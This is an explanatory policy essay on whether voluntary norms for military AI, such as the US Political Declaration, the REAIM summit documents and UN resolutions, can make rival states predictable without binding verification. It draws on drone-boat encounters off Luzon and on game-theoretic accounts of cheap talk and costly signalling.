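# Can voluntary norms on military AI make states predictable without binding verification?

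## What voluntary norms, predictability and verification mean

Voluntary norms on military AI are shared standards for how armed forces build and use artificial intelligence, which governments accept politically but have no legal duty to follow. The best known are the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and 2026. None of these gives one state a right to inspect another. Supporters still expect such norms to make governments more predictable to each other and so lower the risk of unintended war. Critics doubt that promises can do much of this when nobody can check whether governments keep them.

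A recent encounter at sea illustrates what there is to predict. In mid-June 2026, a drone boat came upon a Chinese guided-missile destroyer about 105 kilometres northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon. The boat, a 12-foot Lightfish costing around $240,000, belonged to a Californian company, Seasats, rather than a navy. *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) describes how the boat tracked the destroyer by radar from about ten nautical miles away and closed to several hundred metres. The destroyer altered course, and nobody fired. Seasats's chief executive, Mike Flanigan, said afterwards that the company did not know what the Chinese crew intended. Reuters confirmed the ship's type and the location in a report published by The Straits Times as *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine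 waters* (2026).

The destroyer's captain probably knew even less, including whether the boat was armed, whether a person was steering it, and for whom. Ukrainian drone boats have hit Russian warships in the Black Sea, a Houthi one struck a Saudi frigate in 2017, and on 12 July, four weeks after the Luzon encounter, the United States used drone boats as strike weapons in combat for the first time, against Iranian targets. A ship's identification transponder doesn't prove who controls it, and as Altman and Rogoway point out, neither does a flag on deck or a service's name on the hull. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that there are no clear legal rules on when an uncrewed vessel becomes a warship.

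Suppose that the Lightfish belongs to the US Navy and the vessel it meets is a Chinese drone boat. This is plausible, as *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026) reports that autonomous boats helped escort an American army vessel. Each commander, who may be ashore, has to guess whether the other boat will give way, how close is too close, and whether the other government would treat the loss of its boat as a nuisance or an act of war. Navies may well shoot at uncrewed craft more readily than at crewed ones, since armed forces already do so in the air. Each commander also has to guess what their own boat will do.

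In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) use "AI" to mean machines performing tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene helped develop the Declaration. Under this definition, military AI includes payroll software and tools for screening promotions, as well as more visible systems such as drone boats.

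Rivals worry about a narrower set of uses. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some existing weapons may already qualify. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it finds a target. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. In practice, people tend to go along with what a machine recommends, a habit researchers call automation bias. Early-warning systems search sensor data for signs of an attack. Nuclear command and control is the system through which leaders control nuclear weapons and would order their use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from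 the UN's disarmament research institute, cautions that secrecy makes any detailed account of AI in that system partly speculative, though several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to use AI in nuclear decisions.

### Three things to predict

Predictability between states is how accurately one state can forecast another's conduct. A forecast can be right about one aspect of that conduct and wrong about another.

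Predictability has three levels. The top level is policy, meaning what a government has decided to build, allow and forbid, such as whether Beijing would let a drone boat fire without human approval. The middle level is what the forces do in an actual encounter, with a tired watch officer on duty or a boat out of radio contact. The bottom level is how the AI system itself behaves, for instance what its image classifier does when the light, the waves and the shape ahead match nothing in its training data.

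Governments know their own policy and can at least describe it truthfully, but they have less control over their forces. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled too slowly. An autonomous boat beyond radio range poses the same problem, since nobody can call it back.

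A government may not know how its own AI system will behave. Holland Michel (2020) wrote in *The Black Box, Unlocked* that AI "should do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons. But autonomous systems do not always perform in use as they did in testing, and Holland Michel (2021) warned in *Known Unknowns* that some of their failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

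So a government can be sincere and still mislead. Suppose it promises that its autonomous boats will keep 500 metres away from crewed ships, and its engineers' tests show that they do. Then, in fog, one boat's software classifies a low grey hull as open water, and the boat goes too close. The promise accurately described what the government intended and believed, but it could not warn other states about a fault the government didn't know existed.

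Predictability also differs from restraint, which means forgoing or limiting a military use of AI that would bring an advantage. A navy that announces it will sink any drone boat within a kilometre of its ships, and always does so, is predictable even though it is aggressive. A government that secretly decides against autonomous weapons is restrained, but its rivals can't predict its behaviour because they don't know about the decision.

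Much of the diplomacy aims only at predictability. It usually relies on confidence-building measures, such as notifications, data exchanges and hotlines, to reduce uncertainty and misjudgement between states. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these measures need not limit a country's development or adoption of AI. They also do little against a government that wants a confrontation. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, but from 2020 their troops still fought deadly clashes there. CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of firearms.

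### Binding and verified are separate properties

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a commitment. Binding verification means verification procedures, such as inspections, that a state is legally obliged to accept. Existing agreements may have legal force, a means of checking compliance, both or neither. These two features are easily confused because some famous arms treaties had both.

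| | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
| **Not legally binding** | Vienna Document (on military activities in Europe) | Political Declaration (on military AI) |

The Vienna Document is unusual because its participants admit one another's inspectors under a political commitment rather than a treaty. The Political Declaration has neither the legal force nor the outside verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments that endorse it agree that military AI should be open to audit, but Steene and Jenks explain that a state's own defence personnel do the auditing and that the state need not show outsiders anything.

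CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which reviews attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards, finds that an agreement's legal status has had "little to no bearing" on its success. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War, but they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, whose members restrict exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. This is a judgement from case histories, and another historian might sort the cases differently. But the explanation behind it is plausible: states hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind, and such restraint lasts only if each side has some way of seeing what the other is doing.

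States can check each other's compliance without inspectors. Under the missile agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "national technical means", meaning their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, perhaps because its drafters assumed that other states would notice a battleship under construction. The lack of inspections in the norms on military AI would therefore matter much less if rivals could watch each other's AI as they once watched missile silos.

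### Why military AI is hard to read from outside

Voluntary norms mostly cannot make states predictable without binding verification, because so much of the capability is software. A bomb or boat that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that does not, and the 2024 CNAS study predicts that autonomous weapons will be almost indistinguishable from remotely piloted ones. An analyst can count boats in a satellite image but cannot tell which ones will act on their own, and a software update can change that overnight. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) adds that private firms lead the development of AI and that many of its applications have both civilian and military customers, so outsiders struggle to judge how far a state has advanced, or even whether the makers of a given system intended it for military use.

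The 2021 CNAS paper acknowledges that AI could also make military power easier to assess, as well as harder, by helping intelligence services collect and analyse far more than they do now. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. But better analysis helps most with things that leave traces, such as ships, bases and exercises, and code on a closed military network leaves few.

Speed is a separate difficulty because it removes the pauses in which people revise their guesses. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that when opposing systems respond to one another within microseconds, a crisis could worsen too quickly for any commander to negotiate a way out. This is called a "flash war". It remains hypothetical, but financial markets offer a partial precedent, since trading algorithms, some of them quite simple, have interacted in complex ways. Two programs can each work as designed and still interact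 in a way that neither team foresaw. A navy that completely understood its own boats and had a full description of its rival's could therefore still be wrong about what happens when they meet.

A system that passes its tests in a desert cannot be relied on to do as well in snow if it has not met those conditions before. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that this matters for allies who share models and training data as well as for rivals. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) links the same weakness to weapons that misclassify their targets and to unpredictable outputs that escalate a conflict. The problem is worst in early warning, because machine learning generally needs a great many examples and there are almost no examples of nuclear attacks. AI has improved enormously since CNAS researchers made that point in 2021,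 but better models do not supply the missing data.

All this makes it hard to learn about a rival's policy even from what it does in plain view. Suppose a Chinese drone boat rams an American one. If a crewed ship had done it, American officials would ask whether the captain was acting on orders. With an autonomous boat, they must also ask whether anyone intended the ramming. China could blame a malfunction even if it had ordered the ramming, so American officials might not believe that explanation when it was true.

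### What supporters and critics claim

Supporters start from rivals' shared interest in avoiding an accidental war. Persi Paoli and colleagues want states to "set common rules and share knowledge on military AI" to increase predictability. The argument is strongest for rules that solve a coordination problem, where each side does best by following the rule if it expects the other to follow it. Two drone boats on a collision course both gain from an agreed way of passing, and neither gains from secretly ignoring it, so the rule needs no inspector. But states must first agree on such a rule. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the voluntary code for encounters at sea did not cover such craft, Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

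Shared knowledge can help in a similar way, since a government that learns how a rival tests its systems can better guess how those systems will behave. Romansky therefore argues that confidence-building can work through exchanges of information, without verification. Puscas concedes that because these measures are voluntary, they are harder to verify and leave room for deception, but observes that their voluntary character has sometimes given states a reason to join and comply.

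Critics answer that the dangerous cases are prisoner's dilemmas. Where autonomy wins battles, each side gains by breaking the common rule whatever the other does, though both lose if both break it. The critics' main premise is shared by researchers at CNAS who are sympathetic to confidence-building measures. They warned in a 2022 paper that restraint on both sides may break down when neither has a way of checking the other's compliance. A country that gives up a capability because it believes its adversaries are following a code of conduct leaves itself exposed if they cheat, and a government that plans to cheat can sign the same text as one that plans to comply. If the critics are right, voluntary norms make states predictable mainly where those states had little to gain from breaking them.

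## The voluntary commitments on military AI and who has accepted them

The two-page *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* sets out ten measures that states should apply when they develop, deploy or use military AI. States that endorse it promise that they "will" do so. The text does not ban any weapon, limit autonomy or mention nuclear weapons. It mostly concerns how armed forces manage their own technology, including who reviews and tests new systems, who trains the operators, and whether operators can switch the systems off.

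The wording gives each government considerable discretion. Six of the ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately". For example, states should take appropriate steps to comply with international law and put appropriate safeguards in place. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) counted this breadth as a strength because many countries could easily agree to such practices. The drawback is that a foreign government can seldom identify a particular act as a breach.

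Even a precise rule helps a rival only if the rival can tell whether a state follows it. The judgements in the right-hand column below are based on the Declaration's wording and on what armed forces normally keep secret.

| Measure | What states should do | Could an outsider observe compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and apply the principles | Partly: a policy may be public, daily practice mostly is not |
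| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful | Only if the state publishes its reviews |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons | Partly: the rule may be public, the officials' decisions rarely are |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | No, without the data and test results |
| E | Ensure that personnel take appropriate care | No |
| F | Let their own defence personnel audit methods, data and documents | No |
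| G | Train users, and those who approve use, to know a system's limits | Partly: outsiders may hear of courses, but cannot tell what people learned |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Only if the state publishes them |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | Rarely: a satellite image may show a trial but not its results |
| J | Have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Not before an incident or a staged demonstration |
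| Added pledge | Make their endorsement public and release "appropriate information" on implementation | Yes |

Outsiders can clearly verify only the pledge to publish, and a state could arguably honour it with a web page that restates the ten measures.

Measure J of the Declaration matters most in an encounter at sea. Suppose a Chinese crew watches an American drone boat approach at speed and then stop suddenly 400 metres away. Its operator may have deactivated it, as the measure recommends, but the engine may also have failed, or jamming may have cut the radio link. If the boat keeps coming, the crew cannot tell whether it lacks an off switch or its operator chose not to use it.

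The measures could still make such moments rarer. A properly tested boat, with an operator who knows its limits, should surprise its own navy less often, and a navy that understands its boats can describe them more accurately to others. This benefit doesn't depend on inspectors, but without them other governments have to trust that the testing happened.

### The Declaration's endorsers and its present status

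The Declaration began in February 2023 as a statement by the United States alone. Two months later, CNAS warned that it "could easily die on the vine" without a significant American effort, which the United States made for a while. In November 2023, Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it. China and Russia were not among them. The endorsers held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. According to the programme of a UN side event on the Declaration, their joint work consisted of expert exchanges, sharing best practices, and helping states that wanted to build their own expertise.

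This work stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. It is unclear whether the Declaration still describes American policy, because the text contains no expiry date and no withdrawal procedure.

Later American documents move away from the Declaration's approach without contradicting it. Just Security reports that the AI strategy the Department of War released in January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" of the technology. The Declaration also calls for lawful use, but it adds commitments to testing, training and senior oversight. A foreign planner cannot tell from the Declaration whether American commanders still follow those additional commitments.

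Governments also leave treaties. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) mentions reports that several countries intended to quit the convention banning anti-personnel mines. But a government must give at least six months' notice before leaving that convention, so the other members learn of the decision before it takes effect. A government can drop a political declaration without telling anyone. This makes voluntary norms worse for predictability, a disadvantage separate from their lack of inspections.

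### The three REAIM documents

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits. Companies, universities and campaign groups attend alongside governments, and each summit has ended with a document that states may endorse.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
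| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 on the latest list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the totals for The Hague and Seoul and the record of the two powers. China accepted the first summit's document, though press reports sometimes omit it from the supporters of both early summits.

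Sources give three figures for A Coruña, each correct for its date, because governments could evidently still endorse the declaration after the summit. When the summit closed on 5 February, 35 of the 85 states attending had signed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). By 26 February, RSIS counted 40. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 by name. That is still well below the total for Seoul.

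The documents have become more practical over time. The Blueprint for Action listed 20 actions on the effects of AI on peace and security, responsible use, and future governance. Just Security found that it gave little detail on how states should carry them out. The organisers therefore devoted the third document to implementation. REAIM (2026) invites governments and others to keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and name an official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work. It also says that systems should come with "defined use cases" for which engineers have tested them.

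The paragraph on confidence-building measures bears most directly on predictability. Under it, states should share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review. They should also hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, explore visits to one another's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of these measures are voluntary, and the information sharing and visits are subject to national security. The document also calls for "verification", which here means only checking that a system meets its specification.

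So the text that would reveal the most to rivals attracted the fewest signatures. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates said that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement. RSIS also mentions the American threat to annex Greenland and the momentum lost when the summit slipped from 2025 into 2026. Afina's explanation and the delegates' could both be true, and the number of signatures doesn't show which mattered more. If Afina's is the main one, voluntary norms face a trade-off between how much they reveal and how many governments will accept them.

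The American refusal fits a wider change of policy, but China's is harder to explain. In 2024 China objected mainly to the Blueprint's language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, although two months later it agreed to human control over such decisions in a joint statement with the United States. That objection cannot explain its refusal in 2026, because the Pathways to Action contain no nuclear language. An independent commission set up by the Dutch government to advise the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject, but the drafters left it out, along with proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts.

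The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose government helped found the summit, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. The critics describe the problem in the same way.

### Votes and talks at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Its disarmament resolutions do not bind states, but governments put their positions on record when they vote, and a changed vote gives other governments some evidence of a change in policy.

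The United States voted for a UN resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, approved the 2024 resolution by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). On 6 November 2025 the committee approved the successor, whose main practical step was a three-day meeting, by 166 votes to 5. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the explanation in which the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

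On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly voted on that text and on two related ones. The United Nations recorded these results:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |

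Mexico's nuclear resolution demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, although both endorsed the Pathways to Action two months later. Governments that accept general advice on responsible AI can therefore still refuse a specific demand about their nuclear weapons.

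Small changes in these totals mean little, because some delegations miss votes. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports 156 votes in favour in committee in November 2025. The same resolution received 164 in the full Assembly less than four weeks later. It is safer to compare votes in the same body. In the full Assembly, support for the yearly resolution hardly changed, from 166 votes on 2 December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), to 164 in 2025. Votes against rose from three to six.

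The resolution's meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. It was the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that speakers discussed the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. The options included a binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions about killing people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and participants broadly agreed only to keep talking.

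Other governments remain interested. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use. Support also grew that autumn for the committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

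### The 2026 review conference on conventional weapons

States also discuss autonomous weapons separately under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and 128 countries have ratified it. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

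In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Even without a treaty, a shared definition can make states somewhat more predictable, because governments that describe their weapons in the same terms are less likely to misread each other's statements.

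The members then held a week-long review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and nearly 100 states supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia opposed this. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

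Participants interpreted the result differently. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that states would start drafting an international instrument and would need to work out which weapons the law of war might ban and which it should only regulate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. Because "elaborate" does not specify a legal form, the drafting could produce a treaty, another voluntary text, or nothing. Campaigners who believe soft norms delay treaties will see this as two more years lost.

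Even a treaty without inspections, like the Biological Weapons Convention, would give states things the Political Declaration lacks, such as a formal list of members and perhaps a procedure for leaving. Just Security predicted that a weak mandate in November would bring loud calls to negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But the states that opposed binding talks in Geneva could decline to join that treaty.

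### Norms without the major powers

By the end of 2026, the governments whose misjudgements of each other would do the most damage had largely not accepted the voluntary norms. Russia did not attend the summit in A Coruña.

Critics conclude that such norms are nearly empty. A Dutch promise to test autonomous boats properly tells a Chinese commander nothing about American ones. Just Security adds that a large share of the world's AI technology comes from the United States, so a norm will spread less easily without American backing. The prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described could also weaken the commitment of states that have signed, if they come to think they are restricting themselves while their rivals move ahead.

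This last worry is weaker than it looks, because states that endorse the texts accept so little restraint. A navy gains from testing its boats and training its operators whatever its rivals do, so a Dutch admiral who learned that Russia had skipped such tests would have no reason to skip them too. But if a competent navy would have tested its boats anyway, a rival learns little from a state's promise to test them.

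Defenders of the norms reply that they can still make participating states more predictable. RSIS doubts that the superpowers' absence makes REAIM irrelevant, since middle powers started it and can keep it going. Predictability also matters between particular pairs of states, and many dangerous pairs do not include a superpower. Greece and Türkiye, which have long disputed the waters and airspace of the Aegean, are both on the Spanish ministry's list. If both published how they review and test their drones, each could predict the other's conduct somewhat better, whatever the United States or China did.

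Rival states have rarely both endorsed the Pathways to Action. Pakistan has endorsed it but India has not, and Armenia has but Azerbaijan has not. When only one rival has endorsed the norm, the other can read whatever that state publishes and give nothing in return, so the endorsing state has a reason to publish as little as it can. It may still choose openness in the hope that a better-informed rival will be slower to panic, but this depends on how far the rival believes what it reads.

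Refusing to sign can also be informative, but the refusals at A Coruña are hard to interpret. A refusal alone doesn't show whether a government wanted to avoid limits on autonomous weapons or stayed out because of a quarrel over Greenland. The American case is clearer only because the refusal came with a reversed vote, an explanation of that vote and a published strategy. Together they let other governments forecast with some confidence that the United States will resist international limits on its military AI.

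The Philippines has endorsed the Pathways to Action, but China and the United States have not. The document therefore gives a watch officer in the waters off Luzon almost no help in predicting what Chinese or American drone boats will do.

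## When a promise that cannot be checked is still informative

Suppose that China and the United States had both endorsed the Pathways to Action. Neither could have inspected the other's boats, so the endorsements would have helped a watch officer off Luzon only if a promise can be informative when nobody can check it. Such a promise can sometimes be informative, depending largely on what the government making it would gain by lying. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a fairly exact account of this.

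### Rules that need no enforcement

When two drone boats meet head-on, neither navy cares whether they turn right or left, as long as both turn the same way. Once Chinese programmers expect American boats to turn right, their best choice is to make their own boats turn right too. The Americans expect this, so they have no reason to change.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people settle on such a rule when they cannot talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) retells his famous example, in which people have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where. Grand Central Station was the obvious place at the time, and it was a good choice simply because everyone could expect the others to think of it. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Turning right is a focal point for drone boats because crewed ships that meet head-on already turn right.

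Most military uses of AI have no tradition comparable to the customs of the sea. For example, no custom sets how long engineers should test an image classifier. Governments can fill the gap by talking, and Farrell and Rabin think talk usually works better than a ready-made focal point because people can fit an agreement to the situation. They call talk "cheap" when it is costless, non-binding and impossible for the listener to verify. They use two tests to judge whether a cheap message is credible. It is "self-signalling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if the speaker would have a reason to carry it out once the listener believed it.

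"Our boats turn right" passes both tests. A navy whose boats turned left would gain nothing from the lie except a collision.

Agreeing on a rule through talk is harder when the two sides want different rules. China might want foreign drone boats to stay five kilometres from its ships, while the United States might prefer 500 metres. Both might prefer either rule to none, yet each could keep announcing its own distance, leaving them without a rule. Farrell and Rabin note that haggling can use up much of the gain from agreeing, and that a fixed convention may then serve both sides better.

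### Careful testing or rushed deployment

Testing differs from steering because a navy that cuts its tests short gains something. Suppose two navies, A and B, are each developing an autonomous boat and must choose between testing it carefully and rushing it into service. If both test carefully, neither falls behind and both get boats that seldom do anything alarming, an outcome worth, say, 4 to each. If both rush, neither falls behind, but they share the sea with many unreliable boats, which is worth 2 to each. If only one rushes, it gets 3, because its boats are at sea first but cause some accidents. The careful navy gets 0, because its boats are still in trials while half-tested foreign ones approach its ships.

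| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Care is the best reply to care, because 4 beats 3, and haste is the best reply to haste, because 2 beats 0. Either pattern can therefore last once both navies expect it. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will test carefully. On average, A gets

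4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

from testing carefully, and

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

from rushing. Care is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is greater than two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds the choices are equally good. If A is 60% sure of B, it expects 2.4 from care and 2.6 from haste, so it rushes. At 70% it expects 2.8 from care and 2.7 from haste, so it tests.

A navy that rushes when it is 60% confident in its rival would still prefer that both sides tested carefully, and it would not cheat a rival it trusted. Ten more percentage points of confidence would lead it to test carefully, without any inspector or penalty. Voluntary norms have their best chance with governments like this. If the payoff from rushing alone were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and A would do better to rush however confident it was in B.

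### Aumann's objection

B could promise to test carefully, but the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that an agreement of this kind "conveys no information about what the players will do", in a passage that Charness (2000) quotes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. B would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. If B intends to test carefully, it wants A to do the same, because B then gets 4 instead of 0. If B secretly intends to rush, it still wants A to test carefully, because B then gets 3 instead of 2.

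Farrell and Rabin accept that the promise is not self-signalling, but they still "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring two such players to the better outcome. One reason is that the promise is self-committing. If B thinks that A believes it, B gets 4 by keeping it and only 3 by breaking it. Another is that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

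Both arguments are logically consistent, so Charness tested them on students in Barcelona. In each round, one member of a pair could write a message saying which of two moves they intended to make, and then both chose. Partners changed every round, so nobody had a reputation to protect. In the version of the game with the same two-thirds threshold as the example of the two navies, both players made the cooperative move in 21% of pairings without messages and 84% with them.

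The order of events mattered, as Farrell had suspected. In another version, Charness made the senders commit to a move before they wrote the message. Messages then helped much less, and the results were not dramatically different from those without messages. This is a reason for caution about norms on military AI. If a government endorses a norm while it is still deciding how to test its boats, the endorsement may lead it to test them more carefully. But many governments probably endorse one after they have signed the contracts and fixed the delivery dates, and then Aumann's objection has most of its force.

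There are other reasons to be cautious about the 84%. The students earned about ten dollars each, and only one member of each pair sent a message, whereas rival governments both make promises. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages, and cooperative choices rose from 19% to only 42%. When Charness had students play a prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate, but they kept only about one promise in ten.

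How precisely a promise is worded can affect how far others believe it. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who wants her employer to think her slightly more able than she is, but not so able that she ends up in a job she cannot do. The employer cannot trust a precise claim, because she would exaggerate slightly, but may be able to trust a rough one, because claiming the next category up would overstate her ability by more than she wants. Similarly, a navy might like foreign captains to think its boats somewhat safer than they are, but it doesn't want them to steer within 50 metres of a boat that cannot see them. The captains might therefore believe "these boats are not ready to operate near other ships" while ignoring a claimed failure rate of 0.3%. This is a better defence of the Political Declaration's loose language than that it makes agreement easier. But a word like "appropriate"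 is probably too loose even for this purpose, since a navy could apply it to almost any boat.

### Two ways to make a promise costly

To be believed, a government can do something that would not be worthwhile if it were lying. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of doing this. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, typically because voters or other domestic audiences would punish them. They sink costs when they pay at the outset, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

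Sinking costs can make a promise credible even when honest and dishonest governments give up the same amount. Suppose A will rush unless B gives it a reason for trust. If B intends to test carefully, winning A's trust raises B's payoff from 2, where both rush, to 4. If B intends to rush whatever A does, winning A's trust raises its payoff only from 2 to 3. B would therefore give up 1.5 to win that trust only if it meant to keep its word. A navy could make such a sacrifice by holding its boats back for an extra year of trials, provided its rivals could see the delay.

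Tying hands has a weakness when applied to military AI, because a parliament can punish only the broken promises it discovers. Suppose a defence minister promises parliament that no boat will enter service without full trials. A minister who plans to rush gains 1 by deceiving the rival, so the expected punishment must exceed 1 to deter the lie. If parliament has a 10% chance of discovering the truth, the punishment itself must exceed 10, which is two and a half times the best result in the game. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) observe in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Fearon's ranking may therefore be the wrong way round for promises about software, because a rival can sometimes see what a government spends even when it cannot see what the government does.

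Political scientists dispute how often voters punish leaders for breaking their word to other countries. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible again when one act both sinks costs and ties hands, as troop mobilisation does. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost, one that governments pay in instalments and one that they can partly recover. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only partly recoverable costs could do so when they were low.

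Recoverable costs suit AI testing fairly well. A navy that builds an expensive test range gets some of the money back, in better boats, only if it uses the range. But a rival has to see that the range exists and have some reason to think the navy uses it.

### How far a signal should change a forecast

Fearon's leaders never bluff, but some real governments would, so a signal usually shifts a rival's estimate without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose a navy knows nothing about a foreign state except that half of all such states test their military AI carefully. Among 100 careful states, 95 would endorse a norm that cost them nothing. Among 100 careless ones, 80 would endorse it too, because they would like others to think them careful. That makes 175 endorsers, of which 95 are careful, or 54%. As a formula:

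(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The endorsement has raised the navy's estimate by four points, which leaves it well below two-thirds, so the navy still does better to rush.

Now suppose the foreign state does something expensive. It publishes a new testing procedure, pays for the staff to run it, and delays two programmes to apply it. Perhaps 70 of the careful states and 20 of the careless ones would go that far. Of those 90 states, 70 are careful, or 78%. This is past the threshold, so the navy should now test its own boats carefully. The percentages and the 50% starting point are illustrative.

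| Evidence | Careful states that provide it | Careless states that provide it | Estimate if the state provides it | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare endorsement | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
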